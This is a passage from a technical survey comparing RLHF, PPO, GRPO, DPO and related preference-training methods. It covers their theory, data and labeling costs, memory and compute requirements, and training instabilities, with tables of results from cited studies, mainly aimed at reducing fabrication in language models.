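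Xu and colleagues later improved PPO with larger batches, normalized advantages and a slowly updated reference model, and it beat DPO in all their experiments. In 2024, Ivison and colleagues found a much smaller advantage for PPO, averaging 0.7 points over five datasets, and PPO was 2.5 points worse than DPO on truthfulness.

### Why a separate reward model can help

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the policy and the reward model can express the same set of rewards, RLHF and direct training on the comparisons have the same solution, however few the comparisons are. When a reference model is used, the proof also requires that the policy can express the optimum. A reward model cannot contain more information about raters' preferences than the comparisons it learned from. Yet in the paper's experiments on summarizing Reddit posts, training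 on new pairs ranked by a reward model, itself trained on the original comparisons, produced better policies than training on the original pairs.

One explanation for why RLHF can outperform DPO is that judging an answer is often simpler than writing one. Networks tend to need less data to learn simple rules than complicated ones. If a simple rule explains the raters' choices, the reward model can learn it, and reinforcement learning then only has to consider policies that are best under some simple rule. DPO has to search among all policies, including many that aren't best under any simple rule.

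Shi and colleagues make the difference concrete by looking at single tokens. In the Lovelace example, suppose the answers naming a city both start with "She" and the abstention starts with "I". A reward model only needs to score the finished answers at 1, 0 and 0.5. A policy has to choose between "She" and "I" before the rest exists, so it needs a value for "She" that takes account of what may follow. Under the reference model, an answer starting with "She" names London 37.5% of the time and Paris 62.5%, and the value is

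$$0.5 \log\left(0.375\, e^{1/0.5} + 0.625\, e^{0}\right) \approx 0.61$$

This is above the 0.5 for "I", so the policy should start with "She" more often than before. If the reference model instead gave London a probability of 0.1 and Paris 0.7, the value of "She" would fall to 0.29 and the policy should abstain more often, even though the scores of the finished answers would be the same. DPO has to learn these token values, which depend on both the reward and what the reference model is likely to write, while a reward model does not need to learn them.

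This can affect how many comparisons each method needs. Shi and colleagues constructed a task with two-token answers in which only *k* of *d* features affect the reward for the first token. With *n* comparisons, a reward model's squared error can shrink roughly as *k* log *d* / *n*, while DPO's can shrink only as *d*/*n*, because the token values depend on nearly every feature. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, *k* log *d* is about 345, compared with a *d* of 1,000 for DPO, ignoring constants.

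The proof applies less to ordinary reward models than these rates suggest. Achieving the better rate requires limiting training to solutions with few features, which is hard to compute. The efficient alternative only guarantees an error that shrinks as the square root of *k* log *d* / *n*. Shi and colleagues prove the lower limit on DPO's error only for samples on the order of *d*² comparisons or more, and at that size the weaker guarantee is worse than DPO's *d*/*n*. Their experiment is more direct evidence. With 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons from a safety dataset, a separately trained GPT-2-large reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward as comparisons became scarcer.

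Swamy and colleagues found a similar difference with the Pythia models. They trained several kinds of reward model from the same checkpoint on the same comparisons. The kind that gave each whole answer one score was the most accurate on held-out comparisons. A model that added up token log-probabilities was less accurate, and DPO's version, which also compares them with a reference model's, was less accurate still. A reward model much smaller than the policy was about as good at picking the best of many summaries as one of the policy's size, which suggests that judging these summaries was simpler than writing them.

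They then tried to remove the reward model's advantage by making summaries hardly harder to write than to judge. In one test they cut the summaries to two words, and a round of training with the reward model then improved on ordinary DPO by only about one percentage point in win rate. In another, they used ROUGE-L as the reward, which measures how much of a human-written summary's wording appears in the same order. A model that can't see the human summary would need to have memorized it to judge by this measure, and could then write it out. The reward model gave no improvement in this test.

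Swamy and colleagues found less support for other explanations. They cite an earlier proof that DPO fails to keep the policy near the reference model unless the data has wide coverage. They accept that this contributes to the gap, but note that adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO does not close it completely. They also nearly tripled the number of prompts for which the policy wrote fresh answers, which hardly helped, so the benefit did not seem to come from the number of samples alone. All these runs used the DPO loss, even those with a reward model, so they provide little evidence about PPO itself.

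Neither team tested factual recall, and the ROUGE-L result is a reason for caution about applying their findings to it. A reward model that scores London above Paris because London is correct must have learned where Lovelace died, and a policy that has learned the same thing could just give the correct answer. On such questions, judging may be no simpler than answering, so a separate reward model might add little. It could help more when it can compare an answer with a document, or when the policy has to choose whether to answer at all.

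### Variants of the DPO loss

The single comparison in Xu and colleagues' counterexample also shows a problem with the DPO loss. If raters always prefer one answer to another, widening the gap between them always lowers the loss, so minimizing it drives the rejected answer's probability to zero. IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) replaces the log-sigmoid with a squared error around a fixed target gap, so training also narrows a gap that is too wide. Su and colleagues class IPO as a relaxed way of fitting reward differences, since its data need only show which answer is better, not by how much.

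KTO trains on single answers, so it has no gap between preferred and rejected answers to widen. It keeps DPO's log-ratio to the reference model but compares it with a baseline, which estimates how far the policy has moved from the reference model overall. Training pushes the log-ratio above the baseline for good answers and below it for bad ones.

ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization) combines SFT and preference training in one loss. It adds a term to the usual loss for imitating the chosen answer. This term raises the odds of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, where the odds are the probability of giving an answer divided by the probability of not giving it. ORPO uses no reference model.

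SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization) also drops the reference model. It scores an answer by its average log-probability per token and trains the policy to score the chosen answer above the rejected one by a set margin. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (Najafi and Fyshe, 2025) notes that SimPO therefore needs fewer computing resources than DPO, but has only β and the margin to limit how far the policy drifts. Without a reference model in the loss, neither SimPO nor ORPO is designed to reach the optimum π\* from the derivation above, so the proofs that DPO and RLHF can reach the same policy do not apply to them.

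## What data each method needs

RLHF and DPO can start from the same preference pairs, but only RLHF can also use unlabeled prompts, because its reward model can score new answers to them.

| Method | Feedback | Other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF with PPO or GRPO | Preference pairs, to train the reward model | Prompts without labels |
| DPO | Preference pairs | None |
| Iterative DPO | A reward model, judge or fact check that can rank new answers | Prompts without labels |
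| KTO | Single answers labeled good or bad | None |
| Reinforcement learning with a fact-based reward | A program or model that checks answers | Prompts, plus evidence or known answers |

Iterative DPO has to rank new answers in each round, and it often uses a reward model to do so, which gives up DPO's advantage of not needing one.

KTO has the lightest requirements, needing only single answers labelled good or bad. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) split *n* preference pairs into 2*n* separate examples and found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. It could still match DPO with up to 90% fewer good examples. Working without pairs could be useful against fabrication, because a fact check can judge a single answer. If every answer a model gives to a question is false, there is no true answer to complete a pair, but KTO can still use them all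 as bad examples. Lambert mentions the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in chat applications as another source of labels, though they record whether a user liked an answer, which may have little to do with whether it was true.

A fact-based reward needs something to check answers against. A known answer is enough for a quiz question, but longer answers usually require documents. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, took prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models, and used GPT-4.1 to select those whose answers contain checkable facts. They saved up to ten web pages for each prompt and dropped prompts with fewer than three. Dropping these prompts makes the checks more reliable, but it probably also removes obscure subjects, where a model is more likely to fabricate. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to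 Reason for Factuality*, found similar filtering of WildChat too noisy. They instead used Llama 4 to write 7,000 new prompts, with both real requests and fact-seeking questions as examples.

### Dataset sizes and label prices

Most public preference datasets are much smaller than those large companies collect for themselves. Chatbot Arena Conversations has 33,000 pairs, according to *Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024). OpenAI's set of Reddit summary comparisons, used again in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), has 92,000, and Anthropic's dialogue dataset has 170,000. Meta collected more than a million comparisons for the chat models in *Llama 2* (2023). It gathered them in rounds, each using the latest version of the chat model, to keep the reward model up to date.

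Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs from about $1 to more than $10, and an AI label less than one cent. He says a smaller contract with a labeling company costs about $500,000, with data delivered in weekly batches over six weeks. At his prices, that would buy roughly 50,000 to 500,000 human labels. *Multilingual Large Language Models* cites an estimate that Llama 2's labels cost $8 million, or somewhat less than $8 per comparison. That is within Lambert's range but does not independently confirm it, because the estimate comes from his own newsletter.

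The price gap between human and AI labels used to be narrower. In 2023, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* estimated $0.67 for a human label and $0.06 for an AI one. *HRLAIF* (2024) reports a cost of ¥6.3 for three people to label one pair, and ¥0.32 for GPT-3.5 to label nine answers to a prompt.

GPT-3.5's cheap labels were much less accurate on problems with a right answer than on open questions. A procedure with extra steps for math and multiple-choice questions raised overall accuracy by 9.75% and cost only ¥0.03 more per prompt. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, the smallest AI labeler often favored an answer for its position. It picked the same position after the researchers swapped the two answers in 56% of pairs, compared with 18% for the largest labeler. Newer AI labelers are probably better, but a developer who buys labels at a hundredth of the human price still has to check them.

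Checking facts by hand is expensive. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cite an estimate of $4 per response. Checking ten answers to each of 4,000 prompts to build their preference pairs would have cost about $160,000, so they used an automatic checker instead.

### DPO on mismatched data

In 2024, Xu and colleagues showed how much DPO's results can depend on the match between the data and the model. They trained Llama-2-7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset of over 30,000 pairs of answers with labels for which answer was more helpful, which was safer, and whether each was safe. If both answers were safe, they treated the more helpful one as the preferred answer; otherwise, they used the safer one. Models not used in training then graded the results.

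| Training | Safety rate | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, after SFT on general instructions | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after further SFT on SafeRLHF's safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, first round | 86.7% | −3.22 |
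| Iterative DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO after the further SFT | 99.6% | 4.47 |

The starting model was trained on Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers, and its answers were unlike those in SafeRLHF. The researchers blame this mismatch for DPO's poor first result. Further SFT on the safe answers raised the safety rate by 16.4 points, although some of that gain may have come from imitating safe answers rather than from reducing the mismatch.

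When both answers in a pair are unsafe, DPO trains the model to favor one unsafe answer over another. Filtering out these pairs improved both safety and helpfulness. It's not surprising that removing pairs of two safe answers made the model less helpful, since those were the only pairs in which the label depended on helpfulness.

In iterative DPO, the model wrote new answers and a learned reward model ranked them. These are also the main components of PPO, and iterative DPO reached the same level of safety. It remained far less helpful, possibly because it refused more often, though the scores alone can't show this. PPO got its result without any of the repairs. These results come from one 2023 model and one dataset, and they concern safety, not fabrication.

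### Why the model's own answers matter

Different models make different mistakes, so a dataset of other models' answers may not contain the false claims that the model being trained tends to make.

Suppose a model can give four answers to "Where did Ada Lovelace die?", with the probabilities in the first column below. Its usual fabrication is Paris, but the dataset comes from another model that tends to answer Bath. Raters prefer London to either city by the same margin as in the earlier example, and β is again 0.5. Assume that training changes only the two answers being compared, and that before normalization it raises one answer's log-probability and lowers the other's by the same amount.

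| Answer | Before training | After comparing London with Bath | After comparing London with Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 30% | 54% | 68% |
| Paris | 49% | 32% | 15% |
| I don't know | 20% | 13% | 17% |
| Bath | 1% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Both datasets contain the truth, and the model fits both perfectly. But it still outputs "Paris" about a third of the time after training on the other model's mistake, more than twice as often as after training on its own mistake.

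In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) prove the stronger statement that a DPO step doesn't change the probability of an answer outside the data. This can't hold exactly in a language model, because updates to other answers also affect that probability. In the table, Paris loses probability because London gains it.

A chosen answer from elsewhere causes another problem if the model would almost never write it. Every pair starts training with a weight of 0.5, however improbable its answers are, so *P²-DPO* (2026) goes too far in arguing that DPO's gradient vanishes for such answers and makes them impossible to learn. But the weight can fall before the answer becomes common. Suppose training raises the chosen answer's probability from one in a million to one in ten thousand and leaves the rejected answer's unchanged. With β at 0.5, the weight drops to 0.09, so the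 model nearly stops learning from the pair while it still almost never gives the answer.

### An experiment with models that read images

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, make a similar argument about improbable answers and add one about single tokens. They show that if the model's most probable next token is false, a training step on a correct token from a source other than the model leaves the false token more probable than every other correct token. Their result doesn't cover the token used in training, which may still become more probable than the false one. So the model might learn the exact wording in the dataset while its usual mistake remains more probable than other correct wordings.

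The researchers tested on-policy data with LLaVA-1.5, an image-reading model from 2023, using two rounds of DPO on about 6,400 prompts. In the first round, the chosen answers were reference answers from existing datasets, and the rejected ones were the model's own fabrications. In the second, the model wrote five new answers to each prompt, and a classifier compared each with the correct answer to estimate the chance that it contained a fabrication. The classifier was trained on 8,400 answers that DeepSeek-V3 had labeled. The researchers used the answer least likely to contain a fabrication as the chosen one and the answer most likely to contain one as the rejected one. They dropped the prompt if all five answers fell on the same side of the classifier's threshold.

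The full method also gave more weight to pairs that the model did not distinguish well. It reduced the share of answers with fabrications on MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions about images, from 61% to 30% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 52% to 25% for the 13-billion-parameter one. On another benchmark, the share of objects in the images that the smaller model mentioned fell from 51.6% to 48.6%, so a little of the improvement may come from the model saying less.

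The researchers then varied the second-round data, without the extra weighting. The middle column below gives the share of 300 image descriptions that mentioned an object not in the image.

| Training of the 7-billion-parameter model | Descriptions with an invented object | MMHal-Bench answers with a fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 61% |
| First round only | 48.7% | 50% |
| Second round, choosing the model's own answers | 13.7% | 34% |
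| Second round, choosing reference answers | 24.3% | 48% |
| Second round, choosing the model's own answers without dropping prompts | 19.0% | 65% |

Using the model's own correct answers as the chosen answers clearly worked better than using reference answers, even though the reference answers were meant to be true. The rejected answers were the model's own fabrications in both cases, so the experiment supports the argument about improbable chosen answers but doesn't test what happens when the model's usual mistakes are missing from the data.

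In the last row, keeping all the prompts nearly doubled the training data but let fabricated answers in among the chosen ones. The model then did worse on MMHal-Bench than before any training. Lambert points out that a chosen answer only has to be better than the alternatives shown, so it may still be wrong.

Pan and colleagues put more weight on the quality of the chosen answers than on who wrote them. In their experiments, better chosen answers consistently helped, while the quality of the rejected ones made little difference. They also show that if the chosen answers stay fixed and only the rejected ones are fresh, DPO essentially imitates the chosen answers. The reference answers had a similar effect in the image experiment. Imitation may not be enough to improve factual accuracy, since Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cite several studies in which imitating unfamiliar facts could make a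 model fabricate more. The best chosen answer for improving accuracy is probably a true one that the model already gives some of the time.

*CroCo* (2026) tested preference pairs in which both answers came from another model. EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings when trained on its own answers, but gained at most 1.7 points, and often nothing, when trained on answers from the smaller aya-3B. *CroCo* attributes the difference to which model wrote the answers, although aya-3B's answers may also have been worse.

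### How fresh the answers need to be

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how much it matters whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is trained on answers from its current version or an older one. Offline DPO used answers that the starting model had generated before training. Online DPO generated new answers with the current model at every step. "Semi-online" DPO updated the model that generated the answers only once every 5, 10 or 100 steps.

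The comparison covered math and chat. In the math runs, a program checked each final answer against the known one. In the chat runs, a reward model scored answers to WildChat prompts, and DPO used the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt as a pair.

| Training | Math500 accuracy | NuminaMath accuracy | AlpacaEval win rate, chat runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 33.9% | 27.3% |
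| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 53.2% |
| Semi-online DPO, every 100 steps | 58.9% | 39.3% | Not reported |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2% | 39.4% | 81.6% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 39.6% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 75.2% |

The offline data also came from the same model, so the gap between offline and online DPO reflects how old the answers were rather than which model wrote them. In math, answers up to 100 steps old worked as well as new ones. The chat runs needed more frequent updates, and updating every 100 steps was too unstable to use. Online DPO and GRPO performed about equally in math, which suggests that the loss function mattered less there than fresh answers.

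The chat runs used only 1,000 prompts. One pass through them took about 32 steps, so a full run of 1,500 steps went through them nearly 47 times. With online training, a small set of prompts can keep supplying new training data because the model writes new answers on each pass.

None of these tests measured fabrication. Training on newly generated answers also does not make up for a reward that ignores correctness. After online DPO on the chat prompts alone, accuracy on Math500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on both kinds of prompts, each with its own reward, raised it to 57.3%.

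### Building preference pairs for factuality

In ordinary preference data, the preferred answer can be false. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) addresses this by adding a true-or-false label to each answer in an existing dataset. Another remedy is to build new preference pairs from the model's own answers.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues sampled ten answers to each prompt and measured each answer's factual precision with VeriScore. From each set of ten, they took the pair with the widest gap in precision, provided that the gap was more than 10 percentage points and the chosen answer's length was within 10% of the rejected one's. Chen, Asai and colleagues used nearly the same method, with eight answers per prompt.

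The length rule can change which pair wins. Here are four invented answers to a request for a biography of Lovelace:

| Answer | Supported claims | Factual precision | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 3 | 100% | 40 words |
| B | 8 of 10 | 80% | 150 words |
| C | 5 of 10 | 50% | 145 words |
| D | 4 of 12 | 33% | 190 words |

A and D have the widest gap, but A is also much shorter. Accurate answers tend to be shorter because they leave out false claims, so across thousands of such pairs DPO could lower its loss just by making the model's answers shorter. The length rule excludes every pair except B and C, which differ by 30 points. In that pair, the chosen answer also has more true claims, so training on it is less likely to teach the model to avoid errors by saying little.

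Two of B's ten claims are still false, and training favors them along with the rest of the answer. The image experiment avoided this by using only chosen answers that its classifier labeled free of fabrication. That standard is harder to meet with long biographies, since a model may not write a single flawless one in ten attempts. Requiring only that the chosen answer be more accurate than the rejected one keeps more of the data. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues did this and got 3,700 usable pairs from 4,000 prompts.

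## What each method costs to run

DPO is usually cheaper to run than RLHF because it keeps fewer models in memory and does not generate new answers during training. But someone still has to write and check the answers in a DPO dataset, and published comparisons often leave out that cost.

### Models in memory

A model takes up much more memory when training updates it than when it only scores answers. With Adam, the usual optimizer, each trained parameter needs about 16 bytes. The parameter takes 2, its gradient 2, a more precise copy 4, and two running averages that Adam keeps take 8. A frozen parameter needs only 2 bytes. If the policy has 8 billion parameters and any value or reward model is the same size, the totals are:

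| Method | Trained models | Frozen models | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, value model | Reference model, reward model | 288 GB |
| GRPO with a reward model | Policy | Reference model, reward model | 160 GB |
| GRPO with a program that checks answers | Policy | Reference model | 144 GB |
| DPO | Policy | Reference model | 144 GB |

These totals leave out activations, the intermediate results that the hardware stores while calculating gradients. An Nvidia H100, the GPU (graphics processor) used in many of the experiments below, has 80 GB of memory, so DPO needs at least two and PPO at least four. Online training often keeps a separate copy of the policy to write answers, which adds 16 GB plus some working memory.

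The value model accounts for 128 GB of the 144 GB difference between PPO and DPO, so GRPO removes most of that difference by dropping the value model. GRPO can also make a reward model unnecessary when a program supplies the rewards. Developers using PPO may still need one in that case, because they often start the value model from a trained reward model. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), training the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 no longer required a reward model after the switch to GRPO.

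The model that scores answers can also be much larger than the policy. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a model with 31.6 billion parameters, NVIDIA used a judge with 235 billion. At 2 bytes per parameter, the judge's weights alone take up 470 GB.

Low-rank adapters (LoRA) reduce all these figures. The developer freezes the model and trains small matrices added to it. If the matrices are 1% of the model's size, they need about 1.3 GB, and the frozen model needs 16 GB. Switching the adapters off restores the reference model, so DPO needs no second copy and fits in about 17 GB. PPO can avoid a second copy in the same way, and its value model can be a set of adapters on the reward model, for a total of about 35 GB. PPO still needs twice as much memory as DPO, but the smaller gap matters little on a modern GPU.

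*Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025) used adapters to run DPO on a 350-million-parameter model with a GPU from Google's Colab service. Adapters save memory, but Hu, Wu and colleagues warn in *OpenRLHF* (2024) that they can make the resulting model worse. Their software can instead move Adam's data to the computer's main memory. Moving just the running averages would free 64 GB of GPU memory for each trained model in the example.

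DPO can also run without the reference model in memory during training. The answers in its dataset are fixed, so a developer can run the reference model over them once, save one log-probability per answer, and unload the model. This reduces total memory from 144 GB to 128 GB, the same as for SimPO, which has no reference model. Iterative DPO can repeat this step each round. PPO and GRPO can't compute these log-probabilities in advance because the policy generates the answers during training.

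### Why writing answers takes so long

A language model writes one token at a time, since each token depends on the ones before it. For each one, the GPU reads all the model's parameters from memory. An H100 can read about 3.35 terabytes per second, so reading 16 GB of parameters takes roughly 5 milliseconds. A 1,000-token answer therefore takes at least 5 seconds, and a 16,000-token answer takes more than a minute. Training on a finished answer is much faster because the GPU can process all its tokens together.

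The GPU can generate many answers at once, using each read of the parameters for all of them. Hu and colleagues found that larger batches made generation much faster. But each unfinished answer takes up additional memory for its own stored data, called the KV cache. *SortedRL* (2026) attributes the limit on speed mainly to repeatedly loading the parameters and these caches.

A few long answers can also delay a whole batch. *EfficientRollout* (2026) timed one batch from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Half the answers finished within 10 seconds and 99% within 30, but the last took about 123 seconds. For three quarters of that time, the GPUs were working on fewer than 1% of the answers.

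The share of training time spent on generation depends heavily on answer length. In *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026), generation took at least half of GRPO training time even for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. *EfficientRollout* measured 58% to 71% for Qwen2.5-7B. *History Rhymes* (2025) found 84% for a code model and 91% for a math model when answers could be up to 16,000 tokens long, and more than 95% when the limit was 32,000 or more.

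Running time also depends on the software. Hu and colleagues timed PPO on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with 1,024 prompts. It took 855 seconds in a competing framework that they had tuned, including 590 seconds for generation, and 471 seconds in their own, including 263 for generation.

Developers now often use most of their hardware to generate answers. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a setup with 16 GPUs for generation and 8 for training the policy. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) used 24 and 8, and kept generating answers while it trained on the previous batch. With this overlap, the policy trains on answers from a slightly older version of itself, which did little harm in the math experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues.

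Scoring the answers adds little time if an ordinary reward model does it, because the model reads each answer once and writes nothing. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) calls the time negligible. NVIDIA's judge for Nemotron is slower because it compares two answers at a time and writes out its reasoning before judging them. Comparing every pair among 16 answers would take 120 judgments per prompt. NVIDIA instead arranged the answers in a circle and compared each one only with the next, which takes 16. With 128 prompts in each training step, that reduced the judgments per step from 15,360 to 2,048.

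### Measured run times

In 2024, Ivison and colleagues trained 13-billion-parameter models on about 60,000 preference pairs using Google's TPUv3 chips. DPO took 9 hours. RLHF took roughly nine times as long, with about 10 hours for the reward model and another 3 days for PPO. The PPO run used 256 chips, but some other runs used 128, so the ratio in chip-hours may be higher. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives a lower rule of thumb, with RLHF costing four to eight times as much to train as DPO.

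Generating answers took more than 95% of the PPO training time in Ivison and colleagues' experiments. Having the model answer 512 prompts at a time instead of 64 cut a run from 60 hours to 12. The policy then trained on answers from slightly older versions of itself, and its average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1. DPO scored 61.0 on the same dataset, so the faster run lost nearly all of PPO's advantage, though differences this small may be noise.

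More recent figures come from *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026), which records the computing used at every stage of Olmo 3. The Instruct models answer directly, while the Think models write out their reasoning first. The table gives the H100 GPU-hours for the final runs.

| Model | DPO | RL, training | RL, generation | RL total relative to DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
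| 7B Instruct | 225 | 472 | 3,305 | 17 times |
| 7B Think | 286 | 4,880 | 4,880 | 34 times |
| 32B Instruct | 775 | 2,853 | 2,853 | 7 times |
| 32B Think | 661 | 27,400 | 68,500 | 145 times |

*Olmo 3* assumes a price of $2 per GPU-hour. At that price, the 32B Think model's DPO run cost about $1,300 and its reinforcement learning run cost about $192,000. During reinforcement learning, the model's answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and the GPUs that updated the policy spent about 75% of the time waiting for them. Reinforcement learning should cost much less for a model that writes short factual answers.

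Reinforcement learning also came after DPO, used different data and served a different purpose, so these ratios do not compare the cost of reaching the same result with each method.

The DPO figures also exclude the compute used to generate the preference pairs. The Olmo team spent about 4.9 million GPU-hours on a separate AMD supercomputer generating data for SFT and DPO and filtering prompts for reinforcement learning. Morrison and colleagues do not break that total down by stage, and an hour on those chips is not equivalent to an hour on an H100. Still, a thousandth of the total would be more than twice the 1,947 GPU-hours that all four final DPO runs took.

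Counting failed runs and experiments also narrows the gap. The team used another 65,000 GPU-hours to develop its DPO stage, or 97% of all the computing it used for DPO. Developing the reinforcement learning stage took about 1.3 million GPU-hours. With development included, reinforcement learning used 21 times as much computing as DPO, compared with 59 times for the final runs alone.

### When the reward is a fact check

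Fact checking is far slower than running a reward model. The original VeriScore took about 2 minutes per answer because it made many separate searches and language model calls. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues reduced this to less than 5 seconds by sending many requests at once, which made online training practical. The faster checker ran eight copies of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

Their hardware figures for training an 8-billion-parameter model, published in August 2025 and unchanged in substance for this comparison, make DPO look much cheaper:

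| Task | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the policy | 16 H100s | 32 H100s |
| Writing answers and running other models during training | None | 8 H100s |
| Checking facts during training | None | 32 H100s |

The 16 GPUs for DPO don't include the hardware used to generate and check its preference pairs. Those pairs took about 40,000 fact checks, ten for each prompt. GRPO made one pass through a similar number of prompts with four answers to each, which took about 16,000 checks. By the settings in the paper, DPO needed two and a half times as many fact checks as GRPO. Both methods also started from the same SFT model, whose training data took another 30,000 checks.

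DPO can still need fewer checks in total if the developer trains more than once. The same checked pairs can be reused for every choice of β or learning rate, while each GRPO run generates new answers that need new checks. At 16,000 checks per run, GRPO's total exceeds DPO's on the third run. A slow checker also leaves expensive training hardware idle during GRPO, whereas DPO's checks can be done before training starts.

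### What developers chose

NVIDIA tried DPO on Nemotron 3 Nano to stop it from calling tools that it had not been given. The report cites DPO's simplicity and "minimal computational overhead", and the training took only 50 steps, but the model first had to write 32 solutions to each of 2,000 problems, or 64,000 in all. DPO worked, but NVIDIA left it out of the released model because reinforcement learning had already achieved comparable results. NVIDIA was using reinforcement learning for math, coding and other skills anyway, so including DPO would have increased the total computation, even if only slightly.

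The Olmo team kept both DPO and reinforcement learning. The team says it put DPO first in the Think models because DPO improved reasoning beyond what SFT could achieve and prepared the model to learn more from reinforcement learning. For the Instruct models, the team also used DPO to encourage shorter answers, and reinforcement learning then improved performance while keeping answers short. Morrison and colleagues justify the expense of reinforcement learning by its gains over DPO of 8 to 13 points on tests of instruction following and 5 to 6 points on tests of complex reasoning, though neither kind of test measures fabrication.

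Smaller teams may not be able to afford both stages. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* recommends SimPO for developers with moderate computing budgets and reasonable preference data. It recommends PPO only for those who can spend several times more on computing and whose preference data covers too few of the answers the model might give.

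## How each method becomes unstable or goes wrong in training

"Stable" can mean that a training method's loss falls smoothly, that its results hold up when settings change, or that the trained model still responds sensibly to prompts unlike its training data. DPO's loss usually falls smoothly because its training answers are fixed, whereas PPO learns from answers and value estimates that keep changing. But a smooth loss is a poor guide to the trained model's quality, and whether DPO is stable in the other two senses is disputed.

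In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare the results with human-written summaries. How often GPT-4 preferred a model's summaries had little relation to the model's DPO loss or to the share of preference pairs that its implicit reward ranked correctly. A developer who tracks only the loss and ranking accuracy can therefore miss that a model is getting worse.

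### PPO's dependence on settings

In 2024, Xu and colleagues showed how badly PPO could perform without careful tuning. They trained CodeLlama-34B on APPS, a set of programming problems, and rewarded programs that passed every test. The table shows the share of problems solved by at least one of five programs. Each row adds a change to the row above.

| Training | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
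|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Plain PPO | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| With normalized advantages | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| With larger batches | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| With a moving reference model | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

Plain PPO more than halved the model's score on introductory problems. Normalizing the advantages puts them on a common scale, so a batch with unusual rewards doesn't cause an outsized update. This change alone reversed nearly all of the drop. Larger batches average out more of the noise in each update. The moving reference model, a running average of recent policies, lets the policy move further from the SFT model. That is fairly safe when tests check every program, but if the reward came from a fallible reward model, it would weaken a useful limit on how far the policy can move.

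The same changes made little difference for dialogue, raising Llama-2-7B's reward score only from 0.706 to 0.718. PPO could therefore be stable on one task and badly damage the model on another.

Hu and colleagues list eleven measures they use to stabilize PPO. Several exist only because of the value model. For instance, they train the value model at 18 times the policy's learning rate and freeze the policy at first so that the value model can catch up.

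### What GRPO fixed and what it introduced

GRPO doesn't need the measures for PPO's value model, and it already normalizes advantages. But a group whose answers all earn the same reward gives the policy no learning signal, and such groups can be common. *EP-GRPO* (2026) logged a run on MATH problems with eight answers per group and found such groups in 59% of training steps, with the share rising from 54% early in training to 62% late. Some increase is expected as the policy improves, since eight correct answers also earn equal rewards, but the computation is wasted either way.

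GRPO can also collapse. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) found that this often happens when models are trained to answer factual questions with a search engine, while PPO is comparatively stable. In one run, the probability of correct answers barely changed at first, then fell slowly between steps 60 and 120 while the reward kept rising. After step 120, the probability dropped sharply, the gradients exploded and the reward fell.

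This happens partly because GRPO assigns one advantage to a whole answer. When a model searches well but draws the wrong conclusion, GRPO penalizes the search too. By step 140, about 60% of wrong answers began with a search that found the same documents as a correct answer's search. Penalizing those searches also made them less probable in correct answers. Improbable wrong answers produce larger updates, which drove the probabilities down further, until the model wrote random tokens. PPO has a value model, so it can in principle reward the search and penalize only the conclusion, which may be why it is more stable.

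Deng and colleagues added a penalty that applies only when part of an answer is losing probability, and only to the tokens responsible. The penalty prevented the collapse and improved average results on seven question-answering benchmarks by 45% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 37% for a 7-billion-parameter one, relative to ordinary GRPO. The gains are this large partly because ordinary GRPO did so badly.

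Search tools make the problem worse, but it can occur without them. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that GRPO without tools could also lower the probability of correct answers or barely raise it. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) tested a version of GRPO that gives extra weight to wrong answers. One of two runs with identical settings stayed fairly stable, while the other collapsed after about 78 steps.

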